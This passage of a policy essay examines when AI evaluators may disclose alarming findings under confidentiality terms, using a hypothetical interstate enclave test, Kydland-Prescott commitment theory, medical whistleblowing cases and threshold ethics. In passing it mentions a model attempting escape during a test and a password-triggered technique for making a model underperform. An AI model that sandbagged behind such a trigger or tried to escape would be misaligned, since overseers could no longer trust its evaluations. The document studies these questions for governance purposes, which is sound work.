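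These cases do not show that evaluators can generally speak this freely. ComplexDiscovery notes that the relevant contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI or Irregular needed anyone's consent. OpenAI promised to set up "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside testing, which suggests that the existing ones were inadequate. The incidents had also left traces on other people's computers, and those people were free to report them, whereas no outsider would see a weapon plan that a model wrote in a private test.

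### What an evaluator could do after an alarming finding

An evaluator working under OpenAI's published terms might find that an unreleased model can produce a workable plan for a biological weapon. The evaluator could tell OpenAI immediately, but it could tell a government only if OpenAI approved in writing or a law or court order required the disclosure. Any other warning to a government would override the agreement.

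In METR's spring pilot, the evaluator could have described the plan in its private report to the company. It could also have published a general conclusion that some models at the participating companies were dangerous, but the company concerned could have withdrawn before approving any of the supporting facts. Under the November 2026 terms, METR could publish its conclusion about Anthropic and add that it depended on redacted evidence, but could not publish that evidence if Anthropic objected. Neither OpenAI's excerpts nor METR's summary of the spring pilot names an authority to warn or sets a deadline for doing so.

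The November terms are the most useful of these, but two rivals could not copy them unchanged. Anthropic could show METR its secrets because METR does not build competing models, and Anthropic redacted them from the public report so that other developers would not benefit. In the State A test, the evaluator is State B, a competing developer. State A would want to hide from State B much of what Anthropic was willing to show METR, so the two states would need either a neutral reader they both trusted or a program that read the material inside the enclave.

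METR's redaction statements would be easier to adapt. State A and State B could use a one-bit alarm to signal that the run contained something that would change how a reader understood the two labels. After an escape attempt, the alarm would warn both governments not to rely on a pair of "low" labels, without revealing why. But METR's statements came from people who had read the evidence and could judge whether it mattered.

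## The case for holding to rules fixed before the results

The main argument for a rule that keeps findings secret is that State A might not have submitted its model for testing if it had expected State B to announce anything State B found alarming. Without the test, there would have been no finding. The rule looks indefensible once an enclave has held a complete plan for a biological weapon and the plan's existence must stay secret, but State A had to decide whether to submit its model before anyone knew the result.

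### Three meanings of "absolute"

A government that wants absolute release rules could be asking for any of three things:

- No exceptions: the policy has no emergency clause, so the enclave releases the agreed labels and nothing else, whatever happens.
- No departures: everyone follows the policy as written, including any exceptions it contains. This rules out overrides.
- No changes after the fact: the parties cannot alter the policy for results already obtained, so an amendment applies only to later runs.

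An emergency clause conflicts only with the demand for no exceptions. Suppose the two states agree beforehand that a program in the enclave will check the biological answers for a workable weapon plan and send both governments a one-bit alarm if it finds one. If the alarm goes off, both states are still following their policy exactly, and its text has not changed since the run began.

A release policy without exceptions does little to protect State A if State B breaks it at will, or if a frightened public can push both governments into adding an exception right after an evaluation. Arguments for keeping promises therefore do not necessarily count against an emergency clause.

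### Why the best plan looks wrong afterwards

The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that one argument had long weakened the case for binding central banks by rules. A bank with discretion could adopt any policy that a rule would prescribe, so the rule appeared to add nothing. By the same reasoning, an evaluator seems only to gain from the freedom to decide later, since a State B that was free to choose could always choose silence.

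Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this reasoning leaves out the decisions other people make earlier, based on what they expect the authority to do. For example, once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. But if a government were known to cancel patents whenever that was efficient, inventors would have little reason to invent.

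The problem arises even when motives are good. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives the example of a government that wants only the welfare of its citizens. Once people have saved, taxing the income from their savings no longer discourages saving, but taxing wages still discourages work, so the government takes all the income from savings. People foresee this and save nothing, which leaves everyone worse off than if the government could have bound itself to a moderate tax.

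A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's mathematics fits confidential evaluations well. Let S be the benefit to society, x the number of capable models that owners submit, and d the amount that evaluators disclose beyond the agreed results. The best rule that anyone could set in advance satisfies

∂S/∂d + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dd) = 0.

An evaluator who decides after the run treats submissions, x, as settled, and so ignores everything after the plus sign and keeps disclosing until ∂S/∂d = 0. But owners submit fewer models when they expect more disclosure, so dx/dd is negative. If each extra submission is valuable, the expression after the plus sign is also negative, and ∂S/∂d must be positive for the sum to be zero. The best rule therefore stops disclosure at a point where disclosing a little more after the run would still do some good. As a result, even an excellent rule will look too strict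 to anyone who judges it only after seeing the results.

The best amount of extra disclosure may still be more than zero. Kydland and Prescott note that economists ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly. Rules can also depend on events. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that later economists showed a central bank does better with a rule that states in advance how it will respond to economic shocks than with discretion. But a simple rule that ignores circumstances, such as a fixed rate of inflation, may do worse than discretion because the bank cannot react to unforeseen events. A disclosure policy with an emergency clause resembles the rule that responds to shocks, while a policy without exceptions resembles the fixed inflation rate.

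### The commitment argument

Applied to confidential evaluations, the argument for strict rules has four premises:

1. An owner submits its model only if it can predict what the evaluation will reveal.
2. An evaluator that is free to decide after the run will be tempted to reveal more than the agreed result.
3. The owner foresees this and stays away, or submits a weaker model.
4. The world loses more knowledge through these missing and weaker models than it gains from the extra disclosures.

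If all four are true, strict rules yield more knowledge overall, even though they sometimes suppress an important finding.

An enclave is an unusually good way to make such a commitment. Kydland and Prescott had to rely on laws and delays, and suggested that new economic rules take effect only two years after Congress passed them. In the State A test as agreed, State B cannot give in to temptation because it never receives the transcript. State B's officials face the temptation again wherever they can learn of a danger, for instance by reading the answers.

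### When an owner will take part

A short calculation shows how much uncertainty an owner will accept. Let V be the value of taking part, p the chance of an extra disclosure and L what that disclosure would cost the owner. Taking part is worth V − p × L on average and staying away is worth nothing, so the owner joins if

p × L < V.

With V = 10 and L = 100, the owner joins only if p is below 10%. At 5% it expects to gain 5, and at 20% it expects to lose 10. The decision depends on the owner's own estimate of p, so a trustworthy evaluator that can't prove it is trustworthy is no better off than an untrustworthy one. A government that could not survive the loss would want p to be even lower.

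Small risks also add up. If the value of 10 comes from a programme of 20 runs, and each run has an independent 1% chance of an extra disclosure, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep that chance below 10%, the risk in each run would have to be about 0.5% or less.

The owner may also protect itself by submitting a less capable model. Suppose p is 20%, and a weaker model would bring State A a value of only 6 but expose it to a loss of only 20. State A expects to lose 10 by submitting its best model and to gain 2 by submitting the weaker one, so it submits the weaker one. This may be worse for State B than a refusal, because State B would see two "low" labels and be reassured, even though State A never submitted the dangerous model.

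The condition limits p multiplied by L, not p alone. If an emergency disclosure consists only of an alarm, and State A loses 5 instead of 100, State A gains by taking part even if it is certain that the alarm will go off. An owner that would otherwise refuse may also join if there is a narrow clause. For example, without a clause, State A might see a 12% chance that State B's officials will override the policy, causing a loss of 100. The expected loss is 12, and State A stays away. With a clause, it sees a 10% chance of an alarm that causes a loss of 20. The chance of an override falls to 3% because officials now have a permitted way to give a warning. The expected loss is then 2 + 3 = 5, so State A joins. These numbers are invented. A vague clause that State B could abuse would raise the expected loss.

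### Do owners really stay away?

The best evidence for holding to rules fixed in advance comes from arms control, though only by analogy. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. In their mathematical model, two states could always find a level of inspection that supported a deal if inspections gave no such advantage. Deals fail when the inspecting state cannot commit to not exploiting what it sees.

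Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because, according to them, it believed that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which they could count by espionage without letting inspectors in.

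These governments mostly feared what a rival would learn, whereas the commitment argument is about what an evaluator will reveal later. The enclave already deals with much of the governments' fear, since State B receives only about 3.2 bits per run. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a method that proved compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the conflict between transparency and security entirely. That advantage would disappear if State B could demand more detail whenever it felt alarmed. Harack and colleagues also describe how a test can double as espionage, for instance by checking whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A right to emergency detail would give a state a reason to write questions likely to produce an alarm.

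Evidence about companies is more mixed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, reports that developers restrict evaluators' access because of security concerns. This supports the claim that owners hold back, although Google funded the project and the main fears were theft and leaks, not deliberate disclosure. But four companies joined METR's 2026 pilot even though they could not veto its conclusions. They could redact non-public facts and leave silently, so it seems an owner can accept an unpredictable verdict if it can limit the damage.

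Evaluators also don't all face the same temptation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes research showing that a central bank may keep inflation low without a binding rule because it wants people to trust it in later years. METR has a similar incentive, since it needs companies to grant it access again. State B may value future tests too, but it gains directly when State A loses a secret or is embarrassed, so reputation is a weaker restraint on a rival.

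### Selective reporting

Fixing the rules in advance also guards against selective publication, whether or not owners stay away. If the choice of what to release is made after the answers are read, an evaluator could publish only the most frightening ones, or an owner only the most reassuring. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions this risk on the owner's side, and argues that lasting outside access to the same version of a model prevents developers from reporting only their best runs.

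Many scientists guard against the same problem by preregistering their studies, which means recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. A researcher who runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "effect". If State B's staff read a model's answers in 20 categories, and each category has a 5% chance of looking alarming by accident, they too would have about a 64% chance of finding something to announce. If the policy had named one category in advance, the chance would be 5%.

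Researchers who preregister a plan may still depart from it if it turns out to be flawed. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the methodologist Daniël Lakens argues that some deviations make a study's conclusions more valid, for example when something unforeseen happens or an assumption proves false. Researchers should report each deviation and assess how it affects the strength of the test. Undisclosed deviations are the greater danger. Claesen and colleagues (2021) found that most of the early preregistered studies they checked in *Psychological Science* had departed from their plans, often without full disclosure.

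An evaluator could follow the same practice in an emergency. It could release the ordinary labels along with the extra finding, explain why it released more than the labels, and state how many answers it had searched. Readers could then judge how much weight to give the finding. If the policy had set the trigger for the alarm before the run, the evaluator would have little selection to explain.

Reporting a deviation openly protects the owner much less than it protects the readers of a scientific paper. Readers can discount an unplanned analysis, but State A cannot recover a secret once State B has published it, even if State B is candid about its reasons. Allowing justified deviations therefore addresses the worry about selective reporting well, but it is a poor answer to the commitment argument.

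### Owners who have no choice

The commitment argument assumes that the owner is free to refuse to submit a model. If a law required owners to submit their models, and they complied fully, x would not depend on how much disclosure they expected. The term dx/dd would then be zero in the equation for the best rule, so the evaluator's decision after the run would also be the best plan beforehand.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a similar result for companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers distrust silence, but cannot tell whether the company is hiding something or never ran the tests. If the law makes companies disclose whatever they find, fewer of them investigate. Polinsky and Shavell add that this disadvantage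 would vanish if the government could perfectly regulate the testing.

They also show that either system can be better for society when testing is optional, which casts doubt on the claim that strict rules always produce more knowledge. Suppose 100 owners each have a dangerous model. Under strict rules, all of them take part, and the agreed labels expose 60 of the dangers. Evaluators with discretion would expose 90% of the dangers in the models they tested, but fewer owners might take part. If 70 did, discretion would expose 63 dangers, more than strict rules, but if only 60 did, it would expose 54, which is fewer. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI evaluations. The count also assumes that owners drop out at random, but those who suspect their models are dangerous have the most to fear from disclosure, so the untested models may be the most dangerous ones.

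Companies may have less choice about evaluation in future. Hurel and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act introduced obligations to evaluate models, though many outside assessments are still voluntary. No authority could readily compel State A to take part, and a participant that is compelled may still be dishonest. Harack and colleagues describe how an owner could train a model to perform badly unless the question contained a password.

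Pressure to join, even without compulsion, also raises the risk an owner will accept. Harack and colleagues assume that the tested side can always reject an evaluation that would expose its secrets, but point out that other states might take the refusal of a reasonable test as a sign of cheating. If refusing would do the owner harm C, it joins when p × L < V + C. With V = 10, L = 100 and C = 20, State A would accept a risk of up to 30%, up from 10%.

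### When silence destroys trust

People who make the argument also tend to count only the trust that disclosure would destroy. Owners value evaluations partly because a good result reassures other people. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list greater confidence among governments, regulators and customers as one of the two main benefits of giving outside evaluators more access.

Strict silence could reduce that confidence. Suppose State A's model tries to escape, the enclave releases "low" twice, and a defector later reveals that officials in both countries knew about the attempt. Other governments would then have reason to doubt every earlier "low" label. If that doubt cut the value of taking part from 10 to 4, State A would join only if the chance of an extra disclosure were below 4%, so silence meant to encourage participation would have made owners harder to recruit.

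No enclave evaluation has yet produced such a scandal, so any estimate of how far trust would fall is speculative. Much would depend on what the parties had told the public. People who knew from the start that the labels covered only biological and cyber capability would have less reason to feel deceived than people who had heard that the model was "safe".

### Promises nobody would keep

A strict rule also has to be believable. Kydland and Prescott describe a government that does not want houses built on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist.

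A promise by State B to stay silent whatever it learned could fail in the same way. If its officials read that a rival's model could help someone start a deadly pandemic, they would be under great pressure to speak, especially because the people at risk never agreed to the policy. State A knows this, so if it puts the chance of such a finding at 2% and the chance that State B would then speak at 90%, its estimate of p is 1.8%, even if the treaty allows no exceptions. State A also has no idea how much State B would reveal or to whom.

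Hardware can make a promise of secrecy believable, but only by keeping officials unaware of any danger the evaluation finds, so neither government can act on it. If people can read the results, a narrow emergency clause may be more believable than a total ban on disclosure, because officials might actually follow it in a catastrophe. For example, the clause could allow them to send one agreed alarm but require them to withhold everything else.

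Even Kydland and Prescott left room for emergencies. They wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and thought changing them could be made slow and difficult "in all but emergency situations". A release policy with an emergency clause can meet the same standard of simplicity if State A can easily tell whether State B has stayed within the clause.

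## The case for warning others in breach of the rules

Suppose State B's staff can read the answers in the biological test and find a complete, workable plan for a weapon that no country can defend against. The release policy lets them pass on only two labels and has no emergency clause that covers this case. If they warn anyone, they commit an override. A strict rule may have been the best one to agree on beforehand, since State A might otherwise have refused to take part, but the staff must now decide what to do about the plan.

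The argument for warning has four premises:

1. The finding shows a grave and probable harm.
2. The people at risk never agreed to the secrecy.
3. A warning would help avert the harm.
4. No lesser step would do.

The conclusion is that State B may, or must, disclose the danger. Someone could accept all four premises and still believe that a promise binds whatever happens, so the argument also needs the principle that a sufficiently grave danger overrides promises of secrecy. State B may warn others if its promise no longer forbids it. To show that State B must warn them, the argument also needs a duty to protect the people at risk, and that duty has to outweigh the harm the warning would do.

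The closest precedents, all from medicine, are a court case about a therapist and two disputes between researchers and the drug companies that paid them.

### Tarasoff and the unwarned victim

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but he was clearly talking about Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered that all copies and Moore's notes be destroyed, and stopped further attempts to confine Poddar.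 Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

That is the account her parents gave when they sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that these facts, if true, could support a claim. It held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the therapists had been negligent.

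The American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only show reasonable professional skill, and that the lives warnings might save justified some unnecessary warnings. The therapists also argued that patients would stop speaking frankly if they expected disclosure, which is a medical version of the commitment argument. The court agreed that confidentiality mattered, but held that it had to give way to the extent that disclosure was essential to avert danger to others. It added that therapists should disclose discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as much as they could. In a partial dissent, Justice Mosk would have imposed the duty only on therapists who had actually predicted violence, because he doubted that the profession had a usable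 standard for deciding when a therapist should have predicted it.

*Tarasoff* is a weaker precedent for breaking the rules than it first appears, because the rules already allowed a warning. California's evidence law had an exception for dangerous patients, and the American Medical Association's code of ethics let doctors reveal a confidence when necessary to protect someone. Both provisions worked like emergency clauses, and the court said using them was not a breach of trust.

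The duty also depended on the relationship between therapist and patient. The court found that the police, who had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, had no duty to warn her. State B has no comparable relationship with State A's model or with most of the world's people. It does have one with its own citizens, so the case for a duty to warn is stronger for them than for people abroad.

### Olivieri and Apotex

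Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in inherited blood diseases, tested the drug deferiprone at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children in the 1990s. The drug removes the iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by a committee of inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers set up, describes two trials that the manufacturer, Apotex, sponsored under different contracts. The 1993 contract, for a randomised trial, gave Apotex control over communication of the data until a year after the trial ended. The 1995 contract, for a longer-running trial, had no confidentiality clause.

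In early 1996 Olivieri saw from the longer trial's data that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, which would let iron damage their organs. She told Apotex, which disputed the finding. The chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed her to inform the patients. When she took steps to do so, Apotex ended both trials on 24 May and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else.

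Olivieri told them anyway. She had informed the patients and their doctors by late July, and she met Canada's drug regulator on 14 August. When the regulator would not promise to alert other countries using the drug, she took her results to a conference of American blood specialists that December. In February 1997 she identified a second, potentially more serious risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. This time she told patients the same day she told Apotex.

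A doctors' mutual defence organisation provided Olivieri with lawyers, but the hospital and the university gave her no effective support until January 1999. That month the hospital removed her as director of its programme for these blood diseases, then restored her authority less than three weeks later, after outsiders intervened. The committee of inquiry concluded that Olivieri had met her obligations and that Apotex had acted against the public interest. CAUT exists to defend academics, but the committee's three members worked independently of it and criticised it for intervening too late.

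The committee found that Olivieri had not broken a confidentiality agreement by revealing the risks, because both came from the longer trial, whose contract did not require secrecy. Her lawyers never used this defence, and almost everyone thought she had broken an agreement until new lawyers compared the contracts in 2000 and its importance emerged. The 1993 clause did, however, cover the conference results from the randomised trial. A contract scholar who advised the committee thought that clause void where it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a material risk. It is less clear whether the clause was also void for a scientific conference. State B's officials should therefore check what the policy forbids before deciding to break it.

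The case also gives the commitment argument some support. Olivieri's patients learned of the risk, but researchers lost the study that could have measured it best. Apotex never restarted the Toronto trials. Of the 66 patients in the randomised trial, 59 were in Toronto, and the committee thought the seven left in Montreal were too few to answer the trial's question.

Even so, her reasons for speaking were stronger than State B's would be. Her patients were already taking the drug, and could not give informed consent to keep taking it unless they knew of the risk. Nobody could use her warning to build a weapon, and she was not Apotex's competitor.

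### Dong and Boots

In 1987 the makers of Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three other versions of the same hormone. Both sides expected Synthroid to perform best. According to *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA (Rennie, 1997), the contract Dong signed in May 1988 barred her from publishing or releasing data without the company's written consent, and she kept to it. The university's own rules forbade such clauses, but nobody there reviewed the contract properly.

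Dong's team gave 22 women each of the four products in random order, for at least six weeks apiece. By the end of 1990 the results showed all four were equivalent. Boots, which had taken over the original manufacturer, spent the next four years attacking the study. The university investigated twice and found only minor problems. JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it less than two weeks beforehand because the university's lawyers had told her the university would not defend her if Boots sued.

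Boots was then selling its drug business, which sold for $1.4 billion that March. Boots employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, which reached the opposite conclusion, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. The new owner, Knoll, agreed to let Dong publish only after a newspaper exposed the dispute and the American drug regulator pressured the company. Dong's paper, published in April 1997, estimated that switching to the cheaper products would save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the possible cost of the delay at more than $2 billion. Patients later sued Knoll, which, according to The Nation, offered close to $100 million to settle.

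This harm was very large but mainly financial, so Dong had no emergency to disclose if an emergency requires a threat of death or serious injury. She also had a lesser step available. Rennie points out that the university could have asked a judge whether the clause was reasonable, and a favourable ruling would have let her publish without breaking any promise. State A and State B, however, may have no court that both would obey.

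| | Tarasoff | Olivieri | Dong | State A test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | One death | Organ damage in patients | Mainly higher drug bills | Possibly mass death |
| People at risk | One identifiable woman | Known patients, and others taking the drug | Millions of customers | Almost anyone |
| Secrecy rule | Already had an exception | Covered only one of the two trials | Covered all the data | Covers everything except two labels |
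| Warning | None to the victim | Given in stages | Delayed for years | Undecided |
| Could a warning help an attacker? | No | No | No | Yes |

### The four premises in the State A case

The weapon plan is grave, but the probability of harm depends on several events in a row. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan would work, a 10% chance that a hostile group gets access to the model this year, and a 10% chance that such a group could then carry out the plan. The chance of an attack this year is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 5,000 deaths. These numbers are invented, but State B could estimate the chance that the plan would work fairly well by asking its scientists. The chance that a hostile group gets access depends on how State A guards the model and whether it plans to release it, which State A knows much better. State B therefore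 cannot judge the first premise well without some idea of State A's plans.

The second premise is true for almost everyone in the world. Two governments can give up their own claims by contract, but not those of people in a third country. A defender of strict secrecy could answer that those people would have agreed if asked, because without secrecy there would be no tests and they would be in more danger. This is a fair reply for ordinary findings. It is less convincing for a plan that could kill them, unless even a narrow exception for such plans would have kept State A away. State B's own government made the promise, but its citizens could still object that a government has no authority to hide a mortal danger from them.

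Whether a warning would help depends on who receives it. Tarasoff could have avoided Poddar, and Olivieri's patients could stop taking the drug. An ordinary citizen who hears that a foreign model can design an unfamiliar pathogen can do very little. State A could restrict the model, and scientists could start on a vaccine if they knew roughly what to prepare for. The third premise therefore supports warning State A and scientists more than it supports a public announcement.

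The fourth premise fails in many versions of the case, because State B can usually start by telling State A. This breaks a policy that allows only the labels to be shared, but it reveals none of State A's secrets to anyone new. It mainly harms State B, which reveals some of its questions. State B could then ask State A to restrict the model or consent to a wider warning, and set a deadline for the answer. If State A agrees, no further override is necessary.

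Warning State A first fails if it wants the weapon, since the warning would tell it that its model can provide one. Waiting for a reply can also be slow. Olivieri's lawyers advised her to inform Apotex and wait for its reply before telling anyone else, and about six months passed between her first report and her meeting with the regulator. She dropped this approach when she found a second risk. The deadline for a reply should depend on how soon someone could use the model, so a few days might be too long if the model is already public.

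### Where the threshold lies

Deontologists believe that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they would have the best results. *Threshold deontology* is the view that a promise binds until the harm of keeping it passes some level, after which one may break it. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is among its best-known defenders. Threshold deontology supplies the principle missing from the four premises, and it differs from weighing harms against benefits. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 lives, State B must stay silent even when a warning would save 500 people and only embarrass State A.

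Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such level is arbitrary. There seems to be no moral fact that makes 1,000 lives the right level instead of 900 or 1,100. The verdict also changes abruptly, since State B must say nothing when 999 lives are at stake but may speak if one more person is in danger, even though it could not have broken its promise for that person alone.

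One reply is that a vague threshold can still separate clear cases. A plan that could kill millions is above any sensible threshold, and Dong's drug prices are arguably below it. This answers the complaint about precision but doesn't help with findings that fall in between.

Another reply is to let the threshold rise with the seriousness of the wrong, an approach that Alexander and Moore call "sliding scale" threshold deontology. Let H be the harm that a warning would prevent and L the harm that the breach would do. State B may then speak only if

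H > k × L,

where k is a number greater than 1. Suppose k is 10, a private alarm to State A does 5 units of harm, and publishing the transcript does 100. The alarm is permissible if it prevents more than 50 units of harm, but publication must prevent more than 1,000. This version fits confidential evaluations better because it favours the smallest disclosure that works. The choice of k is still arbitrary, though.

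Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they set a speed limit. Good reasons narrow the choice to a range, and then someone has to pick a number so that people know what to expect. An arbitrary number does little damage if everyone knows it in advance. But in an override, State B picks the number alone after seeing the finding, and State A cannot predict it. This unpredictability is a much stronger objection to overrides than the philosophical one.

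### Warnings that do harm

State B's finding may be wrong. Suppose ten out of 1,000 models can produce a workable plan. Specialists correctly flag nine of the ten, but also wrongly flag 5% of the 990 harmless models, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 or so flagged models, roughly 15%, would be dangerous. If a second team with the same error rates independently checked those models, just over three-quarters of the ones it also flagged would be dangerous. A second opinion is therefore worth a short delay unless the danger is immediate.

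The court in *Tarasoff* tolerated false alarms because an unnecessary warning does a patient little harm. It contrasted warning someone with locking a patient up, for which it had demanded much stronger proof in an earlier case. A false accusation that a rival has a model that can design weapons could end the testing programme or lead to a military response. State B should therefore need better evidence than a therapist does, and better evidence for a public accusation than for a private message to State A.

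Errors also become more likely when several people can each decide to speak. If ten officials have read the answers, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly going public, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. An official who notices that nine equally informed colleagues have stayed silent has reason to doubt their own judgement, although the colleagues may be silent only because they fear punishment.

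A correct warning can also help an attacker. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom distinguished the danger of detailed data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from that of a general idea and that of merely drawing attention to something. Here, the complete plan is hazardous data, the type of pathogen is a hazardous idea, and an announcement that State A's model can design such weapons draws attention. Thieves would learn from the announcement which model to steal, and a third state might speed up its own programme after learning what is possible.

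The size of this risk depends on how quickly defenders can act. Engineers can often fix a software flaw within days or weeks of a private warning, after which an attacker gains little from learning about it. A vaccine usually takes far longer, and a leaked warning is useful to an attacker until the vaccine is ready. State B should therefore be slower to publicise a biological finding than a cyber one, and tell scientists only what they need to start work.

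State B's government may exploit the finding, and this objection most clearly separates State B from Olivieri and Dong. The government could prepare defences for its own population alone, copy the weapon, or exaggerate the danger to justify sanctions. Boots and Knoll hired investigators to look for conflicts of interest among Dong's team, but the team had none, which made it easier to believe. State B always has a conflict of interest, because it gains when State A looks reckless.

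State B can reduce this suspicion by giving up the advantages of knowing first. It could inform State A before its own military, or send State A and a neutral body the same message at the same moment. It could also hand over the questions that produced the alarming answer, so that others could repeat the test. This would make the warning more credible, because State B would lose the secrecy of its questions, and a government that had invented the alarm would not want anyone to check it. But these steps would not stop State B from secretly using what its staff have read. Overrides are therefore safest where State B has the least to gain, which is seldom the case between rivals.

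### The 2024 proposal for a reporting channel

Many of these dangers are smaller when the warning goes to a body that can judge it and pass it on quietly, such as the American coordinator that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed in June 2024. The idea came from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw privately tells the people who can fix it before the flaw becomes public. Early, private reports would give "defenders" in government agencies and companies as much time as possible to prepare for a dangerous AI capability.

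In one example from the proposal, evaluators find a hacking ability before a model's release, and the government and developers then use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In another, an improvement to a freely available biological design tool makes it much better at designing pathogens. The proposal also acknowledges a weakness that would affect any such channel. Many of the experts interviewed for it thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead companies to report too much or too little.

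The proposal asked Congress to appoint the coordinator and to strengthen the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey of what AI companies had in place that November, listed no such government coordinator, but it did list some narrower arrangements. Anthropic had promised to notify the American government when a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard, and Google said it aimed to share information about models that posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. The survey found no similar promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

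Private information-sharing was the part of the idea that came closest to surviving. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information on several kinds of risk, including "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute could not tell how the agreement worked in practice.

Later proposals emphasized incidents more than capabilities. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) drew on other security-critical sectors to address AI threats to national security. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, defined incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. A weapon plan written inside an enclave might count under that definition, but a reporting system limited to actual harm would miss it.

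Even a coordinator that both states trusted would not solve State B's problem, because having a reporting channel does not by itself release an evaluator from a promise to stay silent.

### Breaking the rule openly

State B could leak its finding anonymously, or it could announce that it is breaking the policy, explain why and accept the consequences. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 that people who break unjust laws should do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". King thought this showed respect for law in general. State B could follow the same practice even if it believes that the release policy is a good rule and that this case is an exception.

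An open override has practical advantages for State A, which knows what State B disclosed and can answer the accusation. After an anonymous leak, it does not know who spoke, how much they revealed or whether more will follow, so it may suspect every future evaluator. Olivieri was open about her conference results. In August 1996 her lawyer told Apotex that she would submit them without its approval because of an "overriding public interest", and that he would accept the court papers if Apotex sued. But she did not concede that she deserved a penalty, and she had the backing of an organisation that would pay for her defence.

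A penalty can help others distinguish a sincere warning from a strategic one. Suppose State B forfeits 50 units whenever it overrides the rules, perhaps from a deposit that a neutral body holds. A false alarm that would gain it 20 is no longer worthwhile, but a warning that prevents 1,000 units of harm still is. The penalty fails if State B expects to gain more than 50 from a false alarm. It may also deter a true warning if most of the potential victims are foreigners whose lives State B values little.

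Individual officials could face prison or the end of their careers, which may deter some from giving a correct warning. Some statutes protect such officials. The parties could also ask an arbitrator to reduce the penalty afterwards if the danger was real, the evidence was good and State B disclosed no more than necessary. They would have to appoint the arbitrator and fund the deposit before the test, because the two governments are unlikely to agree on either once State B has accused State A of having a model that designs weapons.

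## Emergency clauses written into the release policy

If State A and State B can agree on an arbitrator and a deposit before the test, they can also agree on an emergency clause. Then nobody has to break a promise in order to give a warning, and State A can work out in advance the most it could reveal.

### An exception that a program can apply

Let x stand for everything that happens in a run, including the questions, the answers and any attempt by the model to escape. The ordinary output is f(x), which in the State A test is the pair of labels. Let E be the set of runs that count as alarming, and g(x) the extra information that the clause releases about such a run. The enclave then computes

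F(x) = (f(x), g(x)) if x is in E,
F(x) = (f(x), none) if it is not.

F is a single function, so both states can read its code, approve it and check its attestation before the run, as they would for f. An exception that a program can apply is therefore part of a larger fixed policy. People who want the rules fixed in advance can object to F only because it reveals too much, and State A can calculate how much it reveals. If g has m possible values, the number of possible results rises from nine in the ordinary test to at most 9 × (m + 1). The four-valued alarm described earlier has m = 3 and adds two bits.

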